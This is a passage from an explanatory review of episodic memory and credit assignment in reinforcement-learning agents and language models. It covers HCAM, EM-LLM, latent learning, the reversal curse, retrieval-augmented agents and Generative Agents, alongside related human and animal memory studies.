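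Another approach is to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A person who regrets leaving her umbrella at home imagines the same rainy day with an umbrella. Similarly, if an agent could replay a run without the key but with the same apples, the difference in return would measure the key's value, because the rewards from the apples would cancel out. *Look Back* (2026) trains agents with a learned model that predicts such alternative outcomes. The method worked in a simplified version of Key-to-Door with random distracting rewards, and reduced how much real experience the agent needed.

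### Which step of a long task deserves credit

A language agent often has its whole run in its context, so it may not need to search for the early steps, but its developers still have to decide which steps to reinforce. In ordinary GRPO, every action in a run gets the same credit. If an agent takes 29 sensible steps and then makes a fatal mistake, training makes all 30 less likely. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) argues that this is why such methods do worse as tasks get longer. It proposes identifying milestones within a task, so that steps that made progress can get credit even if the agent fails later.

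Other methods estimate the credit for each step more directly. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for the single step, in proportions that depend on how unlikely the model's response was. Its success rates on simulated household tasks and online shopping were the highest among the methods compared. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found that a network trained to predict returns can be accurate overall and still rank individual actions badly, especially those far from the end of the task. Its method instead predicts the chance of eventual success and credits each step for the change in that chance, much as RUDDER does with returns. This improved results on five sets of agent tasks.

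A method called HCAPO is closer to the human habit that inspired TVT. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes it as using a language model to judge the steps of a finished run in hindsight. The language model has an advantage over TVT's agent because it has already learned what keys are for, but it may give a plausible explanation of the outcome rather than the correct one.

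Researchers have mostly tested these methods on much shorter tasks than the ones people manage. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey published in April 2026, reports that credit assignment for language agents had been tested on runs of 5 to 30 turns. According to the survey, estimates for single turns will probably become compute-intensive and unreliable in much longer runs. It suggests dividing long tasks into several levels of subtasks.

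### Whether people assign credit by recall

Some evidence suggests that people recall an earlier choice when they see its result. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 people who chose between two shapes to win gift cards. When the result appeared a few seconds later, activity in the hippocampus and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, showed which shape the person had chosen.

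In another part of the experiment, people had to make a second choice before they saw the result of the first. The same analysis found nothing significant in these areas here. However, an area at the front of the brain carried information about the first choice while people waited for its result. The clearer this information was, the more clearly the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex represented that choice when its result arrived.

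This resembles how TVT links an outcome to an earlier moment, but the delays were short and people knew which choice had led to each result. They could also have kept the chosen shape in mind throughout, rather than retrieving it from episodic memory.

Hung and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned a sequence of actions that led to a reward. They normally mastered the early actions first, but with their attention divided, they mastered the actions nearest the reward first. A Q-learning agent in a corridor also learns the last action first. Attention therefore seems to help people connect a reward with distant actions, although this doesn't show that they recall particular events.

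Research on patience is less relevant than it may seem, because it concerns how much people value future rewards rather than how they learn which past action produced one. For example, *A fragile effect* describes earlier experiments in which recalling happy events made people more willing to wait for a larger reward, with effects of 0.4 and 0.29 standard deviations.

People can also be bad at finding delayed causes. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) had 40 people choose repeatedly between pairs of shapes. In one pair, the right choice earned a point one to five trials later, when a different pair was on the screen. Only nine people met the researchers' standard for preferring the right shape, and only one of them described the rule correctly. Eight people developed an equally strong preference for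 the wrong shape, so some of the nine may have preferred the right one by chance.

Simulated learners solved this task without retrieving any memories. They used eligibility traces, which are marks left by each action that fade at a fixed rate. When a reward arrives, it strengthens each action in proportion to what remains of its mark. If the marks halve on each trial, a choice made three trials ago gets an eighth as much credit as the latest one. Such traces could explain much of human learning over short delays. They would not help much in Key-to-Door, because a mark that lasted for 450 steps would also credit everything the agent did while collecting apples.

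Hirata and colleagues then explained the structure of the task to ten other people, without telling them which shape was which. All ten learned to choose the right shape, after a median of 105 trials. The first group probably struggled because they did not know what kind of connection to look for, which TVT's agent also has to learn from scratch.

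## Recalling a whole event in detail

Temporal Value Transport gives credit to single remembered moments, but many events make sense only as a sequence. Someone who watched a dance last week can go through its steps in order without recalling everything that happened since. In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) designed the Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM) to give agents this kind of selective, detailed recall.

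### Finding the right chunk

HCAM relies on attention, the operation by which a Transformer draws on earlier inputs. Attention compares the present input with each earlier one and returns an average of the earlier inputs, in which better matches have more weight. An ordinary Transformer does this for every step in a fixed window, while an agent with HCAM first narrows the search:

1. It divides its past into chunks of equal length, such as 32 steps, and stores every step.
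2. It also stores a summary of each chunk, which is simply the average of its steps.
3. At each new step, it compares the present situation with all the summaries. This gives every chunk a relevance score, and the scores add up to 1.
4. It opens the k most relevant chunks and applies attention to the individual steps inside each one.
5. It multiplies what it retrieves from each chunk by the chunk's relevance and adds up the results.

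In symbols, the agent retrieves

Σ Rᵢ × attention(x, Cᵢ)

where x is the present input, Cᵢ is the sequence of steps in chunk i, Rᵢ is that chunk's relevance, and the sum runs over the k best chunks. Suppose k is 2 and the best two chunks have relevance scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Their contents count in those proportions, and the other chunks contribute nothing.

Searching N chunks of C steps each and opening k of them takes N + kC comparisons, while attending to every step takes NC. For 100 chunks of 32 steps with 4 opened, that is 100 + 4 × 32 = 228 comparisons instead of 3,200. Each of the four layers in the agent's network does its own lookup, so different layers can open different chunks.

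The Reconstructive Memory Agent also retrieves selectively, but it averages 50 single steps that may each come from a different occasion. HCAM retrieves neighbouring steps together, which preserves the order of events.

### Dances, boxes and new words

Lampinen and colleagues compared HCAM with a Transformer-XL, which attends to individual steps within a window of a few hundred, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with no store of past steps.

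In the ballet task, the agent stands on a small grid among two to eight dancers. Each dancer in turn performs a 16-step dance, with a pause of 16 or 48 steps between dances. The agent then gets an instruction, such as to go to the dancer who danced a square. No single step identifies a dance. For example, the clockwise and anticlockwise circles consist of the same moves in a different order.

In the hidden-object task, the agent faces three boxes in a three-dimensional room. An object jumps out of each box in turn and goes back inside, with a delay of up to 30 seconds after each object. The lids then close, and the agent must look away before going to the box that holds a particular object.

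In the word-learning task, the agent learns the names of three new objects and later has to lift the one it hears named. During training, it completed at most two distractor phases in between, in which it had to lift a familiar object. Its memory was empty at the start of every round of learning and testing. The researchers then tested it with more distractors, and with several rounds in a row followed by a question about a word from the first round.

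| Task (per cent correct) | HCAM | Transformer-XL | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballet, 2 dances, short pauses | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 50 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, short pauses | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 | 12.5 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, long pauses | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 | 12.5 |
| Hidden objects, no delay | 96.7 | 82.2 | 33.2 | 33 |
| Hidden objects, 30-second delays | 91.7 | 46.1 | 34.8 | 33 |
| Words, 10 distractor phases | 93.0 | 76.7 | 21.0 | 33 |
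| Words from the first of 4 rounds | 82.8 | 49.3 | 19.8 | 33 |

The most informative result comes from the ballet with eight dances and short pauses. It lasted about 240 steps, which fit within the Transformer-XL's window, so the agent had access to every step but still chose the wrong dancer a third of the time. The version with long pauses is a less fair comparison because it lasted over 450 steps, and the Transformer-XL could look back only 256 steps beyond its current stretch of experience.

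Selectivity alone does not explain HCAM's advantage. When the researchers restricted a Transformer-XL to its 16 best-matching steps, it did no better on the ballet task and failed to learn the word task. Doubling its network's width or depth did not close the gap in word learning either.

The HCAM and Transformer-XL agents learned the training version of the word task about equally well, but performed differently on longer tests. The HCAM agent still did somewhat better than chance with 20 distractor phases, ten times the most it had seen in training. All four of its layers gave more weight to the first learning phase when a question was about the first of four rounds than when it was about a later round. This suggests that the agent answered by retrieving the right event.

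Each score in the table averages only three training runs, and the Transformer-XL's results varied widely between runs. Lampinen and colleagues also found that their original set-up had given the HCAM agent a longer short-term window than they intended. Correcting this lowered some of the agent's word-learning scores, and the table shows the corrected scores.

HCAM also did well on tasks that other researchers had designed. It was right 97 per cent of the time on Passive Visual Match, about as often as the Reconstructive Memory Agent. In a navigation task built from Google Street View images, it matched an agent designed for that task, although it learned more slowly.

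### What the agent could not learn from reward

The agent did not learn what to store from rewards alone. Training does not adjust stored chunks based on how useful they later prove, so the network has to learn from shorter stretches of experience which details to keep. The researchers therefore also trained the agent to reconstruct the image and words it had just received, much as the Reconstructive Memory Agent does. Without this reconstruction loss, the agent scored close to chance in the ballet and below chance in the word task.

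The agent does not learn where to divide its past either, but ends each chunk after a fixed number of steps, even in the middle of a dance. This did little harm in the ballet, where the agent also did well with chunks of 12 steps, shorter than any dance. But Lampinen and colleagues expect that better boundaries would help, as would better summaries than a plain average. They also note that the agent keeps every step it has seen, which is feasible for tens of thousands of steps but not for a human lifetime.

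### Where people divide their experience

People divide what they see into events without being asked to, and they largely agree on where the boundaries are. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes the usual test, in which participants watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful activity ends and another begins. *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment* reports that people place boundaries consistently, even when retested a year later, and that those who are better at dividing an activity into events remember it better.

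Boundaries tend to fall where the situation changes. *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* lists changes in the people or objects involved, their goals, what causes what, and how and where things move. Some boundaries are stronger than others. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, a separate group rated the boundaries in a film as stronger when more viewers had marked them. Large events contain smaller ones, and the boundaries of the large events coincide with boundaries of the smaller ones, whereas HCAM has only one size of chunk.

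The leading explanation, event segmentation theory, is that people keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what comes next. When the situation changes, their predictions fail and they start a new model. Eye movements offer some support. When people watch an actor reach for something, they often look at the object before the hand arrives. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* found that these looks came later around event boundaries, as if viewers were less sure what would happen.

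However, most changes of situation are also surprising, so it is hard to tell whether the change or the surprise creates a boundary between events. In *Prediction error is out of context*, Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) separated the two by showing people series of pictures and later asking which of two pictures had come first. People usually find this easier when both pictures belong to the same event.

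When a single odd picture occasionally interrupted the series, people were right 68 per cent of the time for pairs within an event and 64 per cent for pairs across a boundary. When the task and the reward changed and then stayed the same for six pictures, the figures were 70 and 58 per cent. In another experiment, a counter showed people when the next change was due, and the difference was about as large with the counter as without it. Lasting changes seem to matter more than isolated surprises, although an isolated surprise had a clearer effect in one of the four experiments.

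### Dividing a text by surprise

Surprise is still a convenient signal for a machine, because a language model already calculates how probable each word is. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, used it to divide long texts into events. Their system, EM-LLM, adds a memory to an existing language model without retraining it. It marks a possible boundary at any token (a word or part of a word) for which

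−log P(token) > μ + γσ

Here P is the probability the model assigned to the token, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over recent text, and γ sets how strict the test is. Suppose μ is 2, σ is 1.5 and γ is 1, so the threshold is 3.5. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a surprise of 3.9 and marks a boundary, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3.0 and does not.

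The system can then shift each boundary so that tokens within an event are similar to one another and different from those in other events. When the model needs earlier text, it retrieves the events that best match the current one. It can also retrieve the events just before and after them, because people who recall one thing tend to recall its neighbours next.

In transcripts of three podcasts, the boundaries based on surprise were closest to those that human listeners marked. Fixed-length blocks did worse than random ones on the researchers' measures of how well each block holds together.

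Better boundaries made less difference to the model's answers. Fountas and colleagues used five language models to compare EM-LLM with InfLLM, a similar system that retrieves blocks of fixed length. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, EM-LLM's average score was higher with all five, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points, even with the best version of EM-LLM for each model. The largest gain was in finding a particular passage, where Mistral scored 84 with EM-LLM and 64 with InfLLM. That version of EM-LLM also retrieved neighbouring events, so the boundaries may not account for the whole gain.

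*Episodic Memory for Learning Subjective-Timescale Models* (Crosby, Zakharov and Fountas, 2020) describes an earlier agent that stored a moment only if it was surprising enough, meaning that the agent's prediction error passed a threshold. The agent then learned to predict the next such moment instead of the next step, so it could skip uneventful stretches when it planned ahead.

### How far long contexts replace selective recall

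Many language models can now take in more text than EM-LLM was given in its tests on ordinary tasks, so they have less need for such a memory. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists several 2026 models with contexts of about a million tokens, enough to hold all of *War and Peace*. An agent whose entire past fits in its context can attend to all of it.

Models are also good at finding a stated fact in a long context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored near the maximum on such tests at 512,000 tokens. They did much worse when they had to combine many pieces of the text. In one task, they had to follow balls under cups through a long series of swaps without writing code, and they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy. Opening a few well-chosen chunks would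 not help, because every swap matters.

Performance can still fall as contexts grow. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models and found that overall scores were 24 per cent lower on average when the tests covered lengths up to a million tokens instead of 128,000. The drop was only 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the decline occurred because the researchers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model's context. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that harder questions also lower performance, with leading models doing well on inputs of 128,000 tokens but much worse once the questions became harder.

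Reading selectively can work better than reading everything. Belcak and colleagues stored long documents as files and let a model search them for key terms and read short passages around the matches. Across seven sets of tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than with the full text in its context, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher. The researchers estimate that the search method cost less than a quarter as much, partly because each new token takes more computation when the context is long. Like HCAM, the model searches roughly and then reads closely, but it can choose its own search terms and how much to read.

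They also tested long tasks in which the model's own actions fill the context. Whenever the context reached a limit, the model wrote a summary of its progress and continued from that. Accuracy stayed within about six points of the full-history result, and in most settings it fell by less than two points or rose. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles, both models did slightly worse at every limit than with the full history. Some weaker models lost far more accuracy. Qwen 3 Coder Next, for example, solved 53 per cent of a set of programming problems with its full history, but under 4 per cent with the tightest limit.

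A summary also discards details that may matter later. A short summary of a long series of coin tosses cannot hold every result, so an agent relying on it will eventually be unable to say how the fortieth toss came out. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping the full record outside the context, where the agent can search it. *CorpusQA* (2026) had to use external memory or retrieval for collections of 4 to 10 million tokens because they exceeded the contexts of the models tested.

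## Using old experience for a new goal

An agent that keeps a full record of its past can use that record for a goal it did not have at the time. People also use old experience this way, as when a woman who walks past a pharmacy every day without needing anything there can usually find it when she falls ill. Psychologists use the term latent learning for picking up information that has no present use but may help with a later task.

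### Rats with no use for food

The idea comes from experiments with rats in mazes, which Hugh Blodgett published in 1929 and Edward Tolman later developed. Rats that had explored a maze without reward improved abruptly once it contained food. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but ran to the right places when they later became hungry or thirsty. A Q-learning agent whose values all start at zero would learn nothing from exploring a maze without rewards, because its prediction error would always be zero.

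Experiments on whether latent learning needs the hippocampus have given mixed results. In *Absence of latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, Kimble and Greene (1968) let rats explore either a maze or an open field, then trained them all to run the maze for water. Healthy rats and rats with damage to the neocortex made fewer errors if they had already explored the maze. Rats with hippocampal damage did not benefit, although they explored more than healthy rats.

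In *Latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, Means (1969) suspected that 20 minutes of exploring had been too short for the damaged animals, and tried a simple T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Rats with hippocampal damage needed an average of 3.33 free choices to learn the correct arm if they had visited the maze before, and 5.83 if they had not. But on their first hungry trial, only 5 of the 11 rats with earlier visits chose the arm with food, about as many as would by guessing. The visits had mostly got the rats used to the maze. The same was true of the five rats with damage only to the cortex, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the hippocampus contributes.

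Working with two other colleagues, Kimble himself later found latent learning in rats with substantial hippocampal damage (*Further evidence for latent learning in hippocampal-lesioned rats*, 1982). These rats learned about a complex maze by exploring it, although they ran it poorly overall. The hippocampus therefore seems to help with some latent learning without being necessary for all of it.

Evidence from people is less relevant than it looks. In *Dissociating medial temporal and basal ganglia memory systems*, Myers, Shohamy and colleagues (2003) tested six amnesic patients on what they called a latent learning task. Healthy people who had first seen a colour and a cartoon rabbit at unrelated times were slower to learn later that the colour predicted the rabbit. The amnesic patients learned equally fast with or without the earlier exposure. The exposure seems to have had a lasting effect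 only on the healthy people, and it hindered them rather than helping with a new goal.

### The reversal curse

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks are poor at latent learning and that episodic memory could make up for much of this. One co-author, James McClelland, helped to develop the theory of complementary learning systems, which explains how a fast store protects old knowledge. He and his colleagues now argue that a fast store also lets networks use old experience more flexibly.

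They started from a known failure of language models. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, one sentence stated that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the researchers gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than random words. Yet models handle such reversals easily when the original sentence is in their context.

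Lampinen and colleagues see this as one case of a wider problem. Suppose a model trains on an experience x, a task t and the correct answer f(x, t). The same experience also contains the information needed for another task, t′, which the model has learned to do with other material. They claim that training on t will generally not let the model do t′ later, when x is no longer in its context. Combining the two tasks with the presence or absence of x in context gives four conditions.

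| Condition | What the model receives | Answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction, with context (x, t) | Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Succeeds |
| Trained direction, no context (t alone) | Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Succeeds |
| Reversal, with context (x, t′) | Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Succeeds |
| Reversal, no context (t′ alone) | Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Fails |

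The second condition shows that the model has learned the fact, and the third that it can reverse such a fact. It still fails the fourth, which needs both. The reason lies in how the model trains. Predicting the next word of "Plato taught Aristotle" changes the weights so that "Aristotle" becomes more likely after "Plato taught". Nothing in that sentence rewards the network for producing "Plato" when "Aristotle" comes first. (A real language model would pass all four, because it has read about these two philosophers in many texts that put them in either order.)

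An episodic memory would find the original sentence and put it back into the context, which turns the fourth condition into the third.

### Four tests of latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on four sets of tasks, so they knew exactly what was in each network's training data.

The first used 4,096 codebooks, each of which turned 40 input symbols into output symbols, drawn from a common set of 128. For every codebook, the training documents included its full definition, 64 examples of coded messages, and 64 examples that gave the definition and a coded message together. In some codebooks, certain input-output pairs appeared in the definition but never in a coded message. Suppose a codebook turns A into 7, B into 3 and C into 9, and the training messages contain only A and B. In the key test, the model gets the codebook's name and a message containing only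 C's to encode.

The second set consisted of facts about 1,000 invented things, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that "fep are meeker than dax". The facts used 20 relations, each with a reverse. The model trained on 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of their reversals, and was tested on the remaining 200. One in eight training examples gave a fact in both directions, though never one of those 200, so the model had many chances to learn how each relation reverses.

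The third set, called semantic structure, was closer to ordinary text. It described 1,100 things in 11,000 documents and tested four kinds of inference:

- recognising a fact in different words;
- reversing a relation;
- combining two facts in a syllogism;
- working out the properties of a category from the larger category it belongs to.

Each question had 64 possible answers, so guessing would be right less than 2 per cent of the time.

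The last test posed the same problem the rats had faced. An agent moved through mazes of small rooms and could see only the five-by-five grid of squares around it. Each maze contained 20 objects, 15 of which served as goals during training. The agent only passed the other five on its way elsewhere. In the test, the agent had to go to one of those five. In one version, it learned from rewards in 3,072 mazes that it saw as images. In the other, it learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters.

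Training kept the networks from ignoring information they did not need. The networks that worked with text had to predict all of it, including descriptions of objects they were not looking for. The agents that learned from rewards also had to reconstruct what they saw and read.

### Results with an oracle

For each test, the researchers compared an ordinary network with one that had oracle retrieval, which always found the right memory because the researchers had specified which memories were relevant. The oracle put three to seven documents or episodes at the start of the network's context. At least one was useful, and usually some were irrelevant. The network received this help throughout both training and testing.

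| Test | What the network had not practised | Ordinary network | With oracle retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Coding with certain pairs | Close to zero | Very good |
| Reversals | 200 reversed facts | Close to zero | Very good |
| Semantic structure, strong associations | Four kinds of inference | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Semantic structure, weak associations | Four kinds of inference | Worse | Worse, but better than the ordinary network |
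| Mazes | Going to 5 of the 20 objects | Some success through exploring | Better, but far below its success with trained goals |

The codebooks show the problem most clearly. The ordinary network could recite the definition of a codebook, including the pairs it had never used, but it could code messages with those pairs only when the definition was in its context. It seems that a network can recite a fact and still be unable to apply it.

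A network with retrieval has more text in its context, which might help for reasons unrelated to memory. The researchers therefore trained networks with and without retrieval to predict the same amount of text, not counting retrieved text, which the network never had to predict. They also trained a network without retrieval on much larger batches, so that it learned from far more text, but it still failed the decisive tests on codebooks and reversals. In the text mazes, larger batches and longer sequences helped little unless the original sequences were very short. The content of the retrieved text mattered too, since the benefit of retrieval on the reversals disappeared when the researchers replaced relevant documents with irrelevant ones.

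### Learning to use a memory

Retrieval helped little if the network had not learned to reason from its context. In another reversal experiment, the researchers removed the training examples that gave a fact in both directions. Even with an oracle, the network scored only about 12 per cent on the decisive test. When they removed the codebook examples that gave a definition and a coded message together, the score was about 6 per cent.

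The same thing happened in the mazes. In the main experiment with rewards, the agent went to five goals in a row in the same maze, so what it saw on the way to one could help it find the next. An agent trained with only one goal at a time did well with familiar goals but failed with new ones, even with retrieval. An agent trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also failed.

These failures probably explain why retrieval helped so little with semantic structure, where few documents gave the network practice in inferring one fact from another. They also limit the analogy with human memory, because the fast store supplies the experience but the slow learner must already be able to use it. Large language models have usually acquired this ability from the huge variety of text they train on, so they are better candidates for such a memory than a small agent trained on one game.

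### What the oracle leaves out

The oracle removes the hardest part of remembering, which is finding the right memory when it is needed. People often fail to think of a useful memory in time, and an artificial agent has to pick a few relevant episodes from perhaps millions. The oracle gave especially strong help in the text mazes, supplying only routes through the right maze in which the target object was either the goal or visible along the way. The researchers found that these routes also had to start at or near the agent's current position. Even with this help, the agent remained much worse at finding new goals than familiar ones. Unlike reversing a fact, which takes one step, following a remembered route to a new place takes many correct steps.

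The agent that learned from rewards also had a handicap. For technical reasons, it retrieved the internal states that its network had stored during the original episode. The network had changed since then, so it may have had trouble using those states.

Unsurprisingly, a network does better with the answer's source in front of it. Developers already give language models relevant documents before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that their result partly restates its usefulness. They add that the original experience should help far more when the answer is only implied by what the network practised, since training is enough for answers close to what it practised.

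A network can sometimes answer correctly by association, without retrieving the relevant fact. If its training data did not include the fact that eagles have wings, it may still get the answer right because eagles resemble other birds in the data. This is why the ordinary network did fairly well on semantic structure until the researchers chose wrong answers that were as closely associated with the question as the right ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that association also explains an earlier experiment that seems to contradict their findings. A model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to answer as Latent's AI, it sometimes replied in German. In their explanation, the two facts share enough words for the model to associate them without retrieving either.

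Different training can also remove some of the failures. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained language models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and some other phrases kept intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversals than ordinary ones. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, got about 80 per cent of one reversal task right, while Llama, which learns only to predict the next word, got none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

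The reversal curse therefore comes in large part from next-word prediction, and storing knowledge in weights does not necessarily cause it. But reversals are easy to prepare for because the designer knows in advance what the other question will be. An agent in a maze could likewise practise imaginary routes to other objects, but it would have to guess which routes it will need or practise them all. With retrieval, the agent can wait until it knows the goal, but it must then search its memory, and the search may fail. Lampinen and colleagues expect good systems to use both methods, as brains apparently do when they replay events both during a task and at rest.

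*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent learning" more loosely. The researchers first trained language models on their own unchecked answers by giving every answer in GRPO an advantage of 1. This raised six models' average mathematics scores by 2.4 to 12.9 points. After further training with rewards, the models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models rewarded throughout. But the models were practising the same kind of task that later earned the rewards, while Tolman's rats had learned about food they did not want. The result therefore concerns learning without rewards, not the use of old experience for a new purpose.

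### Agents that find their own memories

Several earlier agents worked without an oracle. They differ in how much of the retrieval they learned for themselves.

Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, built an agent for tasks that come back. Its network is an LSTM, which keeps what it has found out about the current task in an internal state. Normally it loses this state when the task ends. The new agent stores the state together with a cue that identifies the task, such as a pattern like a barcode. When it sees a similar cue again, it looks up the closest match and adds the old state to its present one:

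new state = i × new input + f × previous state + r × recalled state

The network sets i, f and r at each step to control how much each part contributes. The rule for finding the closest match is fixed, so the agent learns only how to use what it recalls. In one experiment, it had to find a hidden goal on a grid of 16 squares, and the barcode showed which of its earlier goals had returned. After a single previous visit, it went almost straight there. Its weights were frozen, so the improvement must have come from the stored state.

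Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, also trained the search. A second network, alongside the one that acts, searches a random sample of stored runs. It compares the present situation with what happened up to each moment in those runs and returns a summary of what happened next. Training adjusts the search to retrieve what helps the agent act well.

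They tried this on 40 tasks in a set of small rooms. The harder tasks combined simpler ones, such as fetching a key and going to a door. All the agents learned from recorded runs and did not explore for themselves.

| Agent (success rate) | 50,000 runs per task | 200,000 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 32% | 45% |
| Retrieval from the same task | 48% | 64% |
| Retrieval from all tasks | 55% | 74% |

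The last row is the most relevant because it shows that experience gathered for one goal helped with another. When a task combined others, 54 per cent of what the agent retrieved came from other tasks, compared with 21 per cent for simpler tasks. However, the agent had trained on all 40 tasks, so none of its goals was as new as the five untrained objects in the mazes.

The largest store belonged to an agent that played Go on a 9×9 board. In *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) gave it about 50 million positions from games between expert programs. At each turn, the agent looked up positions similar to its own, along with the next ten moves, the final board and the winner from each one's game. A separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, measured how similar positions were. The agent learned how to use the retrieved positions,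 which matters in Go because moving one stone can change the result.

The agent's opponent, a program called Pachi, tended to produce positions unlike those in the store. The researchers therefore added about 600,000 positions from the agent's own games against Pachi, and the agent then won more often against Pachi without further training. The store also had to be large. With only 1 per cent of the positions, the agent predicted moves and results less accurately than an agent without retrieval, presumably because the closest match was often poor.

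## Language agents that write reflections on their experience

Unlike the agents just described, a large language model can usually use retrieved text without further training, so developers can give it a memory by saving notes and adding them to its prompt later. Two systems from 2023, Generative Agents and Reflexion, helped establish this approach, and many agents still use versions of it.

### Learning with fixed weights

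*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next. A model's output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness. If the weights stay fixed, past experience can affect the output only through the context.

Suppose an agent finds a cabinet locked and later finds the key in a desk drawer. The program that runs the agent saves a note about where the key was. When another task involves the cabinet, the program puts the note in the model's context, which makes the model more likely to go to the desk first. One event is enough to change the agent's behavior, as in episodic control. But the lesson exists only in the note, so deleting the note removes it.

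### What the characters of Smallville remember

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) created a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, all controlled by the language model then behind ChatGPT. They wanted the characters to behave believably over two simulated days. Each character has a memory stream, a list of everything it has observed, written in plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each entry includes the times it was stored and last retrieved.

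The stream soon became too long for the model's context, and summarising all of it led to vague answers. The program therefore gives every memory a score and shows the model the highest-scoring ones that fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the memory when the program stores it. Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets 8.
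- Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the present situation. The program turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings.

The program then rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose Maria is choosing a birthday present for Wolfgang. Across her stream, recency ranges from 0.80 to 1, importance from 1 to 6, and similarity from 0.1 to 0.6.

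| | Tidied her room | Heard Wolfgang talk about composing |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieved | 2 | 40 |
| Recency, before and after rescaling | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.82 → 0.09 |
| Importance | 2 → 0.20 | 5 → 0.80 |
| Relevance | 0.2 → 0.20 | 0.5 → 0.80 |
| Score | 1.35 | 1.69 |

The older memory scores higher because it is more important and more relevant. The original recency value takes about 138 hours to halve, so the two memories' recency values differ by only 0.17 before rescaling, but by 0.86 afterwards. In a simulation that lasts two days, rescaling therefore makes recency count for much more than its slow decay suggests.

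### From observations to reflections

Characters that relied on observations alone made some shallow choices. When Park and colleagues asked a student character called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory whom he saw often but only in passing. To help the characters draw conclusions, the program has them reflect whenever the importance ratings of their latest observations add up to more than 150. Thirty observations with an average rating just above 5 would be enough. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day.

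Reflection works as follows:

1. The program shows the language model the character's 100 latest memories and asks for the three most important questions they could answer.
2. It uses each question to search the whole stream, including earlier reflections.
3. It asks the model for five conclusions from what it found, with the numbers of the memories that support each one.
4. It adds the conclusions to the stream, with links to the memories they cite.

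One conclusion, which cited four memories, was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Reflections can cite other reflections, so they form a tree with observations at the bottom and more general statements above. When Klaus had access to his reflections, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the system by interviewing the characters at the end of the two days about their memories, plans and acquaintances, among other things. A hundred people ranked answers from the full system, from three versions without some or all of the memories, and from crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those used for chess players.

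| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

If the rating system used its standard settings, the 3-point gap between the first two rows means that the full system's answer would win about 69 per cent of comparisons. Reflection clearly helped, but the raters judged whether answers were believable, which is easier for an agent to achieve than being correct or completing a task. The crowdworkers were also a weak baseline, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

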